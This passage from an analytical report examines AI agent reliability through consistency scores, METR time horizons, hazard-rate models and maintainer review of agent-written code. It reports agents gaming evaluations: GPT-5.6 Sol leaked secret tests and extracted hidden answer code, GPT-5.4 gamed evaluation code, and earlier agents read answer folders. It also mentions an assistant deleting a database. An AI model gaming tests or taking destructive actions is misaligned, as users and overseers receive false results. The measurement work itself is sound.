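The researchers publish their results on a dashboard, *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. Averaged over the two benchmarks, the agents' accuracy ranges from 17% to 80%, but their overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. Gains over time were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. The table compares three of the models, with figures from *Benchmark: GAIA* and from the τ-bench pages for Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. The GPT-5.2 figures are for the version without extended reasoning.

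| | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | March 2024 | December 2025 | April 2026 |
| GAIA, accuracy | 12.9% | 33.2% | 62.8% |
| GAIA, outcome consistency | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| GAIA, overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| τ-bench, accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| τ-bench, outcome consistency | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| τ-bench, overall reliability | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.89 |

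On GAIA, Claude 3 Haiku tied for the highest outcome consistency among the 15 agents, although it answered about one question in eight correctly. It was consistent mainly because it kept failing the same questions. GPT-5.5 answered nearly five times as many correctly but was much less consistent.

The τ-bench figures fit three runs of each task better than the five described in the paper. A success rate of 79.5% matches 62 successes in 78 runs (three for each of the 26 tasks), but no whole number of successes in 130 runs gives that rate. If each task was run three times, GPT-5.5 both succeeded and failed on 5 of the 26 tasks, GPT-5.2 on 6 and Claude 3 Haiku on 7. A difference of one or two tasks is too small to show that agents have become more consistent.

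A user is more likely to ask whether an agent that has done a task once will do it again. The published scores contain the answer, because expanding (2p − 1)² gives

pass^2 = accuracy − (1 − outcome consistency) / 4

and dividing pass^2 by accuracy gives the chance that a success repeats. After a correction for the small number of runs (and taking the paper's five runs for GAIA), this chance on GAIA is about 61% for Claude 3 Haiku, 60% for GPT-5.2 and 80% for GPT-5.5. On τ-bench it is about 56%, 87% and 92%. By this standard, agents improved a great deal.

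But most of that improvement comes from accuracy. A purely variable agent would repeat its successes at a rate equal to its accuracy, and a purely fixed agent would repeat them 100% of the time. For GPT-5.5 on GAIA, those extremes are 63% and 100%, and its actual rate is a little less than halfway between them. GPT-5.2 was at nearly the same point in its own range. So GPT-5.5 can do more than GPT-5.2, but its results are about as variable as one would expect GPT-5.2's to be at the same accuracy.

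Agents also tended to vary the order of their actions from run to run, though the mix of actions stayed similar. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 scored 0.71 for the mix and 0.53 for the order. The researchers attribute the varying order to weak planning. It makes the agent's work harder to audit, but it doesn't matter to a customer who gets the right refund. The researchers accept that some users will want to leave this measure out.

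In some kinds of work, variation between runs may not be the main problem. Toloka's *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* reports that the best model completes 52% of routine business tasks reliably, and that a retry tends to produce the same wrong answer. The company says this happens because agents misunderstand what a company's policy requires. Toloka sells data for training and testing AI systems, so it has an interest in this explanation. But if the explanation is right, many business agents are closer to the fixed agent described earlier than to the variable one.

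Agents coped well with faults. On GAIA, 14 of the 15 kept at least 95% of their normal accuracy, while GPT-5.2 kept only 62%. But the test was milder than it appears from its fault probability of 0.2. In the paper's outline of the software, a faulty call gets up to three automatic retries, which succeed with probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%. If the software follows the outline, only about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) reach the agent as faults. An agent that makes 20 calls would then have about a one-in-three chance of encountering a fault.

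Rewording the instructions reduced accuracy more. On GAIA, the agent with the highest overall reliability lost 23% of its accuracy, which would take it from 68.5% to about 53%. GPT-5.2 lost 27% and GPT-5.5 only 9%, and on τ-bench GPT-5.5 lost nothing. The researchers think the benchmarks differ because an airline agent has so few possible actions that a small misreading matters little, whereas an agent on the open web can start a completely different search.

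Some of the rewordings may have changed the task as well as its style. One rewritten version of the Eiffel Tower question in the paper mentions both France and Paris, which gives away two steps of the answer. In a τ-bench example, a passenger's "3 checked bags" become a few bags, "three total", which a careful agent might reasonably treat as a different request. That example comes from a stronger setting than the one used for the main results. Such errors can raise or lower the score, and the paper doesn't report how common they are.

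Predictability improved, but unevenly. Calibration, which measures how closely an agent's stated confidence matches its actual success rate, rose from 0.36 for Claude 3 Haiku to 0.77 for GPT-5.2 and 0.89 for GPT-5.5, averaged over the two benchmarks. Discrimination is the chance that an agent rated a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing gives 0.5. Across the same three models, it rose from 0.41 to 0.57 to 0.72 on τ-bench, but on GAIA it rose from 0.73 to 0.80 and then fell to 0.76. GPT-5.5's ratings therefore match its success rate better on average than GPT-5.2's do, but on GAIA they are no better a guide for a user who wants to check only the answers likely to be wrong.

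Rule-breaking fell the most. On τ-bench, GPT-4o flagged violations in the equivalent of 50 out of 78 conversations for Claude 3 Haiku, 4 for GPT-5.2 and 5 for GPT-5.5. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common kind. The researchers describe most violations as low or moderate in severity, but the average severity weight for GPT-5.5 is 0.6, slightly above "medium". One or two serious cases among the five are enough to produce that average.

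### Weaknesses of the measurements

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that 26 airline tasks and 165 questions are a narrow sample of what people ask agents to do. Neither benchmark involves writing software, where agents have had the most success, so the low consistency on GAIA is weak evidence about the coding agents that *AI 2027* describes.

The researchers also used only one scaffold for each benchmark, though the choice of scaffold can greatly change an agent's accuracy. On the hardest version of CORE-Bench, the test of reproducing published research, their group's leaderboard page for *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* gives an accuracy of 33% with the general-purpose scaffold that the group also used for GAIA. The same model reached 78% with Anthropic's own scaffold, *Claude Code*. These figures don't measure consistency, but an agent that succeeds more than twice as often could easily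 have a different pattern of failures too. The researchers plan to repeat the reliability test with Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

An earlier version of the GAIA scaffold let agents cheat. They could open a folder containing the correct answers, and many went straight to websites that had published them. The scaffold also lacked a component for reading spreadsheets, so agents failed every task that included a spreadsheet, and the formula counted those failures as perfect consistency. The researchers fixed these problems before producing the final results, and the general trend remained.

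Setting the temperature to zero may make agents look more consistent than they are in ordinary use, where some randomness often improves accuracy. It may also distort the comparison between older and newer models. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, don't offer this setting, so they ran with their makers' defaults. By the paper's classification, four of the seven models released since November 2025 are reasoning models, compared with two of the eight older ones. More randomness in the newer group could hide an improvement in consistency. The paper still finds reasoning models more reliable in general, so the effect probably isn't large.

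Nobody has yet shown that these scores predict problems in actual use. The paper lists real failures, such as the Replit assistant that deleted a database, and argues that its measures could have exposed each weakness before release. This argument relies on hindsight, because the researchers didn't test those products. The evidence would be stronger if companies published their agents' scores before release and counted incidents afterwards.

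### Is reliability separate from capability?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that greater capability ensures reliability only at or near perfect accuracy. An agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent, and it can correctly report 100% confidence every time. But they note that agents haven't reached that accuracy on realistic tasks, and that researchers will keep making harder benchmarks as agents improve. In the meantime, agents with the same accuracy can still differ as the fixed and variable agents do, and developers can find and fix weak points much more easily in the fixed one.

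The formula for outcome consistency implies that an agent with average accuracy A has a true outcome consistency of at least (2A − 1)², the value for a purely variable agent. This minimum is 0 at 50% accuracy, 0.36 at 80%, 0.64 at 90% and 0.96 at 99%. Capability therefore forces consistency upwards, but only weakly at the levels in this test, so agents with similar accuracy can differ in consistency. On GAIA, GPT-5.2 got 33.2% right with an outcome consistency of 0.58, while another agent got 30.8% right with 0.73.

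The overall reliability score is much more closely tied to accuracy. Across the 15 agents on the dashboard, the correlation between the two is 0.92, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. Accuracy's correlation with predictability is 0.93, but its correlation with consistency is only 0.54. A reviewer of the preprint on PREreview, a site for public reviews of research, asked whether the score's components were correlated with each other, in which case the total could count the same property twice.

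The formula for predictability explains much of this. According to the paper, the agents are severely overconfident on τ-bench, and an agent that is always nearly certain of success gets a predictability score close to its accuracy. Its score will rise whenever its accuracy does, even if it never gets better at recognising its mistakes. So a third of the overall reliability score partly measures accuracy, which the researchers wanted to separate from reliability. Their claim that reliability is independent of accuracy is much stronger for consistency than for the overall score.

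Whether the overall reliability gains were "small" depends on the scale. Accuracy had more room to rise because it started near the bottom of its range, while even the weakest agent scores 0.69 for reliability. From Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5, the average failure rate fell by about two-thirds, from 83% to 29%, while the distance from perfect reliability fell by about half, from 0.31 to 0.16. Reliability still lags on this comparison, but by much less than a graph of the raw scores would suggest. Almost all of the reliability gain came from predictability, since the consistency score was 0.72 for both models.

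The meaning of "reliability" is also disputed. Engineers usually define it as the probability that a system works without failure for a given period under given conditions. By that definition, an agent that fails less often on the job is more reliable, so accuracy and reliability can't be neatly separated. The researchers accept the definition but argue that it doesn't yet suit agents, because nobody has agreed on what counts as a failure, which requests an agent will receive or how its surroundings will change. They offer their scores as a working substitute. This is reasonable, but an agent can score well and still be of little use. One agent answered only 26% of the GAIA questions correctly but had an overall reliability score of 0.82, above GPT-5.5's 0.79.

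A company that wants to leave an agent unattended needs to know how accurate the agent must be before the pattern of its failures stops mattering. In their blog post, Rabanser and colleagues put this threshold at 99.9% to 99.999% for high-stakes work, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach it. They also point out that reliability could be improving fast even if it is improving more slowly than accuracy. If the trend in their preprint continued in a straight line, agents would reach perfect reliability in three years.

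They don't believe the straight line, because they expect going from 90% to 99% to be about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%. If so, progress would seem to slow just as agents approached the reliability needed for unattended work. The two curves look similar in the range these 15 agents cover, so we can't yet tell from the data which is right.

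## Success rates as tasks get longer

The two benchmarks that Rabanser and colleagues used contain no programming work, and their scores don't show how an agent's results change as tasks get longer. METR's time horizon covers programming work and accounts for task length. It is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take to do it, that an agent completes at a given success rate. Agents succeed less often on longer tasks, so any claim that an agent is reliable should specify the task length.

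### How METR measures a time horizon

Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). To measure a task's length, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do it as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long (the square root of 1 × 4). When METR has no reliable human time for a task, it uses an estimate.

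These professionals have about five years of experience on average, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, but they start each task with no background on it, like a new hire. An employee who already knew the code would often be faster, so a "two-hour task" may take the person who would normally do it much less than two hours.

Next, METR runs an agent on every task several times, usually six or eight, and a program marks each run as pass or fail. METR then fits a curve to the results:

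chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / T50)^β)

Here t is the human time for the task, T50 is the 50% horizon, and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR estimates T50 and β separately for each agent. It also gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones, so that twenty versions of one problem don't dominate the result. When t equals T50, the formula gives 50%. Setting the chance to 80% and solving for t gives

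T80 = T50 × (1/4)^(1/β)

The 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon if β is 1, and about a tenth if β is 0.6. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, about a quarter as long.

The horizon measures the difficulty of the task, though people often mistake it for the time an agent can work on its own. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do.

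A 50% success rate at a given task length could come from either the variable agent or the fixed agent described earlier. METR found that GPT-5, an OpenAI model released in August 2025, was closer to the fixed one. In six runs of each task lasting 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A purely variable agent with a 50% success rate would have had the same result on all six runs for only about 3% of the tasks. So for most tasks near GPT-5's horizon, a user could have judged from one run what to expect from the next.

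Horizons also differ between kinds of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use. In a note on the method's limits, METR (2026) reports that horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, partly because the models process images poorly. This fits the contrast in *AI 2027* between coding agents that save people days and personal assistants that few people use. An agent with a 50% horizon of one hour on coding tasks might have a horizon of about a minute on tasks that involve clicking through a website.

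### A constant chance of failure

In May 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation for why AI agents succeed less often at longer tasks. In *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, he assumed that an agent has the same small chance of failing in every minute a human would need for the task, however far it has already got, and that any failure ruins the task. Statisticians use the term "hazard" for the chance that something that hasn't failed yet will fail at a given moment.

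The formula follows from the definition of the 50% horizon. An agent has a 50% chance of getting through a task of length T50. A task twice as long is like two such tasks in a row, so the chance is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. A task of length t contains t/T50 such stretches, which gives

S(t) = 2^(−t/T50)

where S(t) is the chance of success. This is the formula for radioactive decay, with T50 as the half-life. The horizon at any other success rate p follows from setting S(t) equal to p:

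Tp = T50 × log2(1/p)

The 80% horizon should therefore be 0.32 times the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon 0.15 times, and the 99% horizon 0.014 times. An agent that succeeds half the time on five-hour tasks would succeed 80% of the time on 97-minute tasks, 90% of the time on 46-minute tasks, and 99% of the time on tasks of a little over four minutes.

The model applies Marcus's argument about accumulating errors to minutes instead of steps. If the model were right, it would suggest that agents rarely recover from mistakes, because the chance of success would depend only on getting through every part of the task. Ord thought it fitted METR's early data about as well as METR's own curve, with one fewer number to estimate. It predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and METR's figure of 15 minutes is well within the margin of error.

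Ord's constant-hazard model did much worse with Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. On the set of tasks METR used at the time, Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, a ratio of 0.09 where Ord's model predicts 0.32. With a constant hazard, the 80% horizon would have been 93 minutes, and Opus 4.5 would have succeeded on about 94% of 27-minute tasks, rather than the 80% on METR's curve.

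Opus 4.5's result alone can't settle the matter, because METR's 95% interval for its 50% horizon ran from under two hours to more than twenty. But GPT-5 had missed in the same direction a few months before. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, gives GPT-5's 50% and 80% horizons as 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes, a ratio of 0.18. Both agents were worse at short tasks than their results on long ones would suggest.

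### A falling chance of failure

In January 2026, Gus Hamilton tested whether the hazard changes with the length of the task. He took the idea from biology. A whale has far more cells than a person and lives longer, yet it doesn't get cancer at a correspondingly higher rate, probably because large animals have evolved better ways of correcting errors. Hamilton wondered whether agents might show something similar on long tasks.

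He fitted METR's data with the Weibull distribution, a standard tool for studying how long things survive. In terms of the 50% horizon, its formula is

S(t) = 2^(−(t/T50)^κ)

When κ is 1, this is Ord's model. When κ is above 1, the hazard rises over time, as it does for a car part that wears out. When κ is below 1, the hazard falls, so the longer something has survived, the less likely it is to fail next. Hamilton found a κ below 1 for every AI model he tested. It was between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models, and about 0.37 for the people who had done METR's tasks.

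Ord accepted the result within two weeks. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he explains that he changed his mind because κ was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone wouldn't have persuaded him, because a formula with an extra adjustable number always fits at least as well. He puts κ at around 0.6 for most agents, with little change over the years. Newer models have a lower hazard throughout, but it falls in much the same way as a task goes on.

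The table shows what each value of κ implies for success rates.

| Length of task | Constant hazard (κ = 1) | Typical agent (κ = 0.6) | Human testers (κ = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 of the 50% horizon | 99.3% | 96% | 88% |
| 1/10 | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| Equal to it | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 times | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| 10 times | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

For a given 50% horizon, agents succeed more often than Ord first thought at tasks far longer than they can usually complete, which makes for good demonstrations, but they fail more often at short, easy ones. An agent with κ = 0.6 and a 50% horizon of five hours would have an 80% horizon of 45 minutes and a 90% horizon of 13 minutes. Its 99% horizon would be about 16 seconds, compared with four minutes under a constant hazard.

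Hamilton describes the pattern as hazards reducing over time, but he and Ord inferred this by comparing short tasks with long ones. METR records whether an agent passed or failed each task, and neither of them looked at when in a run the failures happened. Agents might become less likely to fail as a run goes on, for example because an agent that has understood the problem can repair later slips. The same curve would also appear if some tasks suited the agent and others didn't.

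Suppose half of all tasks suit an agent badly, with a half-life of ten minutes, and half suit it well, with a half-life of ten hours. The hazard on each task is constant. On average, the agent succeeds on 74% of ten-minute tasks, 47% of one-hour tasks and 35% of five-hour tasks. The hazard appears to fall after the first hour because nearly all the successes by then are on tasks that suit the agent. Ord described this effect in his first essay. GPT-5 always completed a third of the tasks and never completed another third, which suggests that differences between tasks explain at least part of the pattern. The low human figure could likewise come partly from pooling people of different ability.

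Success rates also decline slowly with task length in data from actual work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents finished its researchers' tasks without help. In October 2026 they succeeded on 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Under a constant hazard, doubling the length squares the chance of success, so the second figure should have been about 21%. In March the figures were 23% and 13%, and a constant hazard would have given about 5% for the longer tasks. Both months imply a κ between 0.4 and 0.5, if the average task in the longer group is twice as long as in the shorter one. This is a rough check, because the two groups may contain different kinds of work. The kind of work mattered at least as much as its length. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but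 only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

Neither formula is reliable near 100% success. Hamilton compared the Weibull curve with METR's on fourteen language models, and each curve fitted seven of them better. The curves are nearly the same between 20% and 80% success but differ at the extremes. Ord calculates that the 99% horizon is one-twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under METR's. He slightly prefers the Weibull curve because it seems more plausible before looking at the data, and he calls horizons at 99% "deeply uncertain".

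METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. In its note on limitations, it estimates that measuring one would take about 300 very different tasks in each band of length. Faulty tasks would also have to be much rarer than one in a hundred. If 2% of the tasks were impossible because of errors, even a perfect agent would score 98%, and its measured 99% horizon would be zero. Companies that need agents to work unattended care most about success rates this high, but published time horizons are very little help in judging them.

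### The published horizons and their revisions

METR has changed its tasks and its calculations since GPT-5 came out, so two published figures for the same model can differ a great deal. In January 2026, it enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and retested 14 models (METR, 2026). The table below gives the results, with 95% intervals in brackets where METR's January comparison includes them.

| Model | Date | 50% horizon, older suite | 50% horizon, newer suite | 80% horizon |
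|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 17 min (1 h 8 min – 4 h 41 min) | 3 h 34 min (1 h 57 min – 8 h) | 25 min (older suite) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 h 49 min (1 h 50 min – 21 h 8 min) | 5 h 20 min (2 h 50 min – 12 h 9 min) | 27 min (older suite) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | – | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min (newer suite) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (test of an early version) | – | at least 16 h | 3 h 6 min (newer suite) |

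The change of task suite raised GPT-5's estimated horizon by 55% and Opus 4.5's by 11%, and lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, although the models themselves had not changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. Progress also looked faster because the estimates rose for the newer models and fell for the older ones. The doubling time of the 50% horizon, measured since the start of 2024, dropped from 109 days to 89.

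In March METR corrected an error in its curve-fitting software, a penalty that made all the curves slightly too shallow. Removing it cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The figures for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 on the newer suite predate this correction, while the one for Opus 4.6 includes it.

The series gives an estimate of how long agents take to go from succeeding at tasks of a given length 50% of the time to succeeding 80% of the time. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was 3 hours 6 minutes in March 2026. On the same suite, OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 1 minute in April 2025 and GPT-5 had one of 3 hours 34 minutes in August, so the 50% horizon probably passed 3 hours 6 minutes in July, about eight months before the 80% horizon reached it. If the March correction lowered GPT-5's figure by the full 20%, the 50% horizon passed that length in late August, and the lag is about seven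 months.

The older suite gives a somewhat longer lag. There the best 80% horizon reached 25 minutes with GPT-5 in August 2025. The 50% horizon was about 9 minutes for GPT-4o in May 2024 and 56 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. With steady growth between the two, it would have passed 25 minutes in about October 2024, ten months before GPT-5. (Comparing Mythos Preview on the newer suite with the 50% horizons on the older one would give a lag of only four months, but most of the difference would come from the change of tasks.)

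In general,

lag = doubling time × log2(T50 / Tp)

If the hazard is constant and the horizon doubles every seven months, the rate METR found for 2019 to 2025, the 80% horizon lags the 50% horizon by about 11 months, which Ord rounds to a year. If the horizon doubles every four months instead, the lag is six or seven months. With κ at 0.6, four-month doubling gives a lag of 11 months, so the measured lags fit either model. The models differ much more at 99% success, where four-month doubling gives a lag of about two years with a constant hazard and nearly three and a half years with κ at 0.6.

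These last figures depend on the assumption that horizons at every success rate grow equally fast. METR expects this because its 50% and 80% horizons have followed very similar trends. But METR calculates both from the same curve and cautions in its note on limitations that they aren't fully independent, so the similar trends are weaker evidence than they seem.

The lag helps to explain why critics and enthusiasts could both feel vindicated. At any given time, the longest tasks an agent could do were ones it often failed. In August 2025 the best agent completed about half of three-hour programming tasks. By the following spring the best agent could complete four in five of them, but people could now watch it attempt day-long tasks and fail about half of those.

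### Why the horizons are hard to measure

METR's suite has too few long tasks to measure the best agents reliably. The enlarged version contains 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had human completion times for only five of them. None is longer than 30 hours. METR (2026) considered the suite nearly saturated by its February progress report, and in May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The figure of "at least 16 hours" for Mythos Preview therefore doesn't show how far the model exceeds what the suite can measure.

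With so few tasks, a handful can change the result substantially. Much of the rise in Opus 4.6's horizon came from four machine-learning problems, on which it succeeded 86% to 100% of the time, compared with 0% to 50% for Opus 4.5. Descriptions of these problems are public, and METR (2026) reports in a March post on its modelling that the horizon falls from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes if only the private tasks count. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public ones, and METR found no sign of memorised answers. METR suspects that Opus 4.6 is simply good at this type of problem, and that the drop reflects how sensitive the estimate is to a few tasks.

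Failures on very easy tasks can raise an agent's 50% horizon, so a longer horizon does not always mean a more reliable agent. METR's formula gives a strong agent almost no chance of failing a task that takes a person a minute. Real agents sometimes do fail such tasks, and the formula can fit those failures only with a shallower curve, which crosses 50% at a longer task length. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the hypothetical agent was strictly better than the real one. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours.

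This may also explain why Hamilton's estimate of κ for Opus 4.5 was similar to those for other agents. In his second essay, Ord had expected it to be close to the human value because Opus 4.5 had a long 50% horizon but an ordinary 80% one. If a few failures on short tasks flattened METR's curve, the ratio of 0.09 would reflect the formula more than the agent. METR also found that it predicted results on unseen tasks best when it gave all models the same slope, so much of the apparent difference in their slopes is probably noise. With a common slope, Opus 4.6's 50% and 80% horizons are roughly 8 hours 20 minutes and 1 hour 35 minutes, a ratio of 0.19.

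Human time is an imperfect guide to difficulty, too. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AI models with a more flexible curve. He found that difficulty for AI hardly increases between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, but rises steadily outside that range. A model can get from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. The 80% horizons of 2025 were near the top of the 2-to-30-minute range, where a small improvement in ability can move the horizon a long way. Part of the rise from 20 minutes or less to 27 minutes may therefore reflect little improvement, but the later rise from 27 minutes to three hours required a real gain in ability.

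The human times are also rough. In its March post, METR estimates that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. This noise tends to inflate the strongest models' 50% horizons, because METR is especially likely to have overestimated the length of the tasks that look longest. A tentative correction reduces Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 38 minutes. Another possible correction is to include failed human attempts, which METR ignores because people often gave up for reasons unrelated to the task. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculates that including them would raise the models' horizons by 28% to 47%.

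ErnestScribbler, who writes under a pseudonym and used AI for nearly all the code, also found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. The one bias that couldn't be tested with the available data was that METR may have given harder tasks to more skilled people. The evidence that horizons are growing quickly is therefore much better than the evidence for any single horizon, but a claim that agents are unreliable at a particular date depends on the horizon at that date.

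### When the agent cheats

Cheating is a further problem. In June 2026, METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its standard scaffold. METR counts an agent as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden method instead of solving the task. In one case, Sol's trial submissions contained hidden code that revealed the contents of a secret set of tests. In another, Sol extracted concealed source code that described the expected answer.

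METR normally counts such runs as failures. It also calculated what would happen if it counted them as successes or left them out.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | – |

The highest estimate is nearly seven working weeks, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out, while the lowest puts Sol about level with Opus 4.6. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. From other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, it judged that Sol wasn't far ahead of other leading models. (OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication. METR reports that the review didn't change its conclusions.)

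Each way of scoring a run in which the agent cheated measures something slightly different. Counting the run as a failure can understate the agent's capability, because it might have been able to do the work honestly. Counting it as a success would credit the agent with work it never did. Excluding Sol's cheating runs leaves almost no data to constrain the curve, because Sol cheated on several of the long tasks from which METR learns most about a strong agent.

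For measuring reliability, METR's usual practice of counting cheating as failure is the most sensible. A customer who asks for working software and gets code that merely fools the tests hasn't got what she asked for, even if the agent could have written it. She may be worse off than if the agent had openly failed, because she might not notice the problem. On this view, Sol's 11.3 hours is a fair but imprecise measure of how far it could be trusted on these tasks. METR adds that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the figure might change with a different prompt.

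Counting cheating as success made less difference for GPT-5.4, which METR added to its chart in April. *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, an AI-generated news item credited to Smith, reports a horizon of 5.7 hours under the standard rule and 13 hours if cheating counts. The second figure is about twice the first, compared with at least 24 times for Sol.

On 20 November 2026, METR published a broader set of tests in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which evaluated public models on abilities that bear on AI research. The paper's full title adds that these abilities "are getting harder to measure". The new tests include much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises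 a report by MIT Technology Review. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models were weaker at tasks that call for judgement than at coding. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model extensively on work that a program can mark, but this is much harder when success is vague or takes months to confirm. A horizon of many hours on METR's programming tasks may therefore not carry over to work that only a person can judge.

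## Coding agents judged by maintainers and in daily work

A program can check whether software runs correctly, but the people who maintain it also need to be able to read and change the code later. A March study by METR (2026) measured how much difference this makes by asking maintainers, the developers who decide what goes into an open-source project, to review code agents had written for SWE-bench Verified. The agents date from mid-2024 to late 2025, so the study is one of the most direct tests of whether the coding agents of 2025 were unreliable in practice.

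### Four maintainers and 296 changes

Developers usually propose changes to an open-source project through pull requests, which the project's maintainers review and decide whether to merge. METR recruited four maintainers: two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 changes by agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The changes addressed 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems. These are small jobs, which people originally solved by changing about 17 lines of code on average.

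For its main results, METR showed the maintainers only changes that had passed the benchmark's tests, and counted every other attempt as a rejection. It didn't tell them whether a person or an AI had written a change, though they may sometimes have guessed from the style. The maintainers worked without the automatic checks that projects normally run on new code. METR also asked them to overlook missing tests, which favored the agents.

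Maintainers can disagree about what is good enough, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged in the past. They accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore treats 68% as the best score an agent could reasonably get:

adjusted score = share of attempts accepted / 0.68

If maintainers accept 34% of an agent's attempts, its adjusted score is 50%. The automated score needs no adjustment because all the human-written changes pass the tests.

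After this adjustment, maintainers' acceptance rate averaged 24.2 percentage points below the automated score. Without it, the difference was 34.9 points. Together, these figures imply that the agents passed the tests on about 58% of problems and that maintainers accepted about 23% of attempts, or 33% after the adjustment.

The adjustment is fairly rough, but none of the corrections below removes the gap. With only 47 human changes, the true baseline could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, and METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty. The gap would be about 16 points at the bottom of that range and 30 at the top. Dividing by 0.68 also assumes that maintainers sometimes reject good work but never accept bad work. If they accepted one bad change in ten, about half of the agents' test-passing changes would be good enough to merge, rather than the 58% the adjustment implies.

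Maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection: the change didn't fix the problem, fixed it but broke other code, or worked but was badly written or ignored the project's conventions. The reasons shifted as models improved. Maintainers accepted hardly more of Opus 4's work than of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but many more of Opus 4's rejected attempts passed the tests and failed only on code quality. Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on quality. GPT-5 wrote much poorer code than the Anthropic models by this standard.

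To test whether the quality complaints were mostly about small details, METR also asked how close each change was to being acceptable and counted any change at least 80% of the way there as a success. About 85% of the human changes met this standard. The agents' scores were still only about half their automated scores, so complaints about small details can't explain most of the gap.

Part of the reason may be that coding agents are trained heavily on work that a program can grade. METR's *Research Update* (2025), an earlier and smaller comparison, gives documentation as an example of work that is hard to test automatically.

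METR's most important caveat is that the agents had no chance to revise their work. People usually revise a pull request after getting comments, and the 47 human changes were the final, merged versions, so the maintainers were in effect comparing agents' first drafts with people's finished work. If one round of comments had fixed half of the rejected changes that passed the tests, the agents' adjusted score would have risen from 33% to about 45%. METR suspects that better instructions could also solve many of the quality problems, and it doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of passing review.

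The study measures how well agents work alone, which is what the forecast is about. It supports the claim that the coding agents of 2025 often failed, even at small tasks, if success means code that maintainers would accept without further work. For Sonnet 4.5, METR estimates that the 50% time horizon on these problems falls from about 50 minutes under the automated grader to 8 minutes under maintainer review. But each agent made only one attempt at each problem, so the results don't show whether it would fail the same problems again. They also don't cover any model released after September 2025.

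### Are merge rates improving?

The automated scores rose 9.6 percentage points a year faster than the maintainers' acceptance rates. If this continued, benchmarks would increasingly overstate agents' usefulness. But the standard error is 5.5 points, which gives a 95% interval from about −1 to 20 points a year, so the data are consistent with no difference in trend. The table shows how much the estimate depends on the choice of data, with standard errors in brackets.

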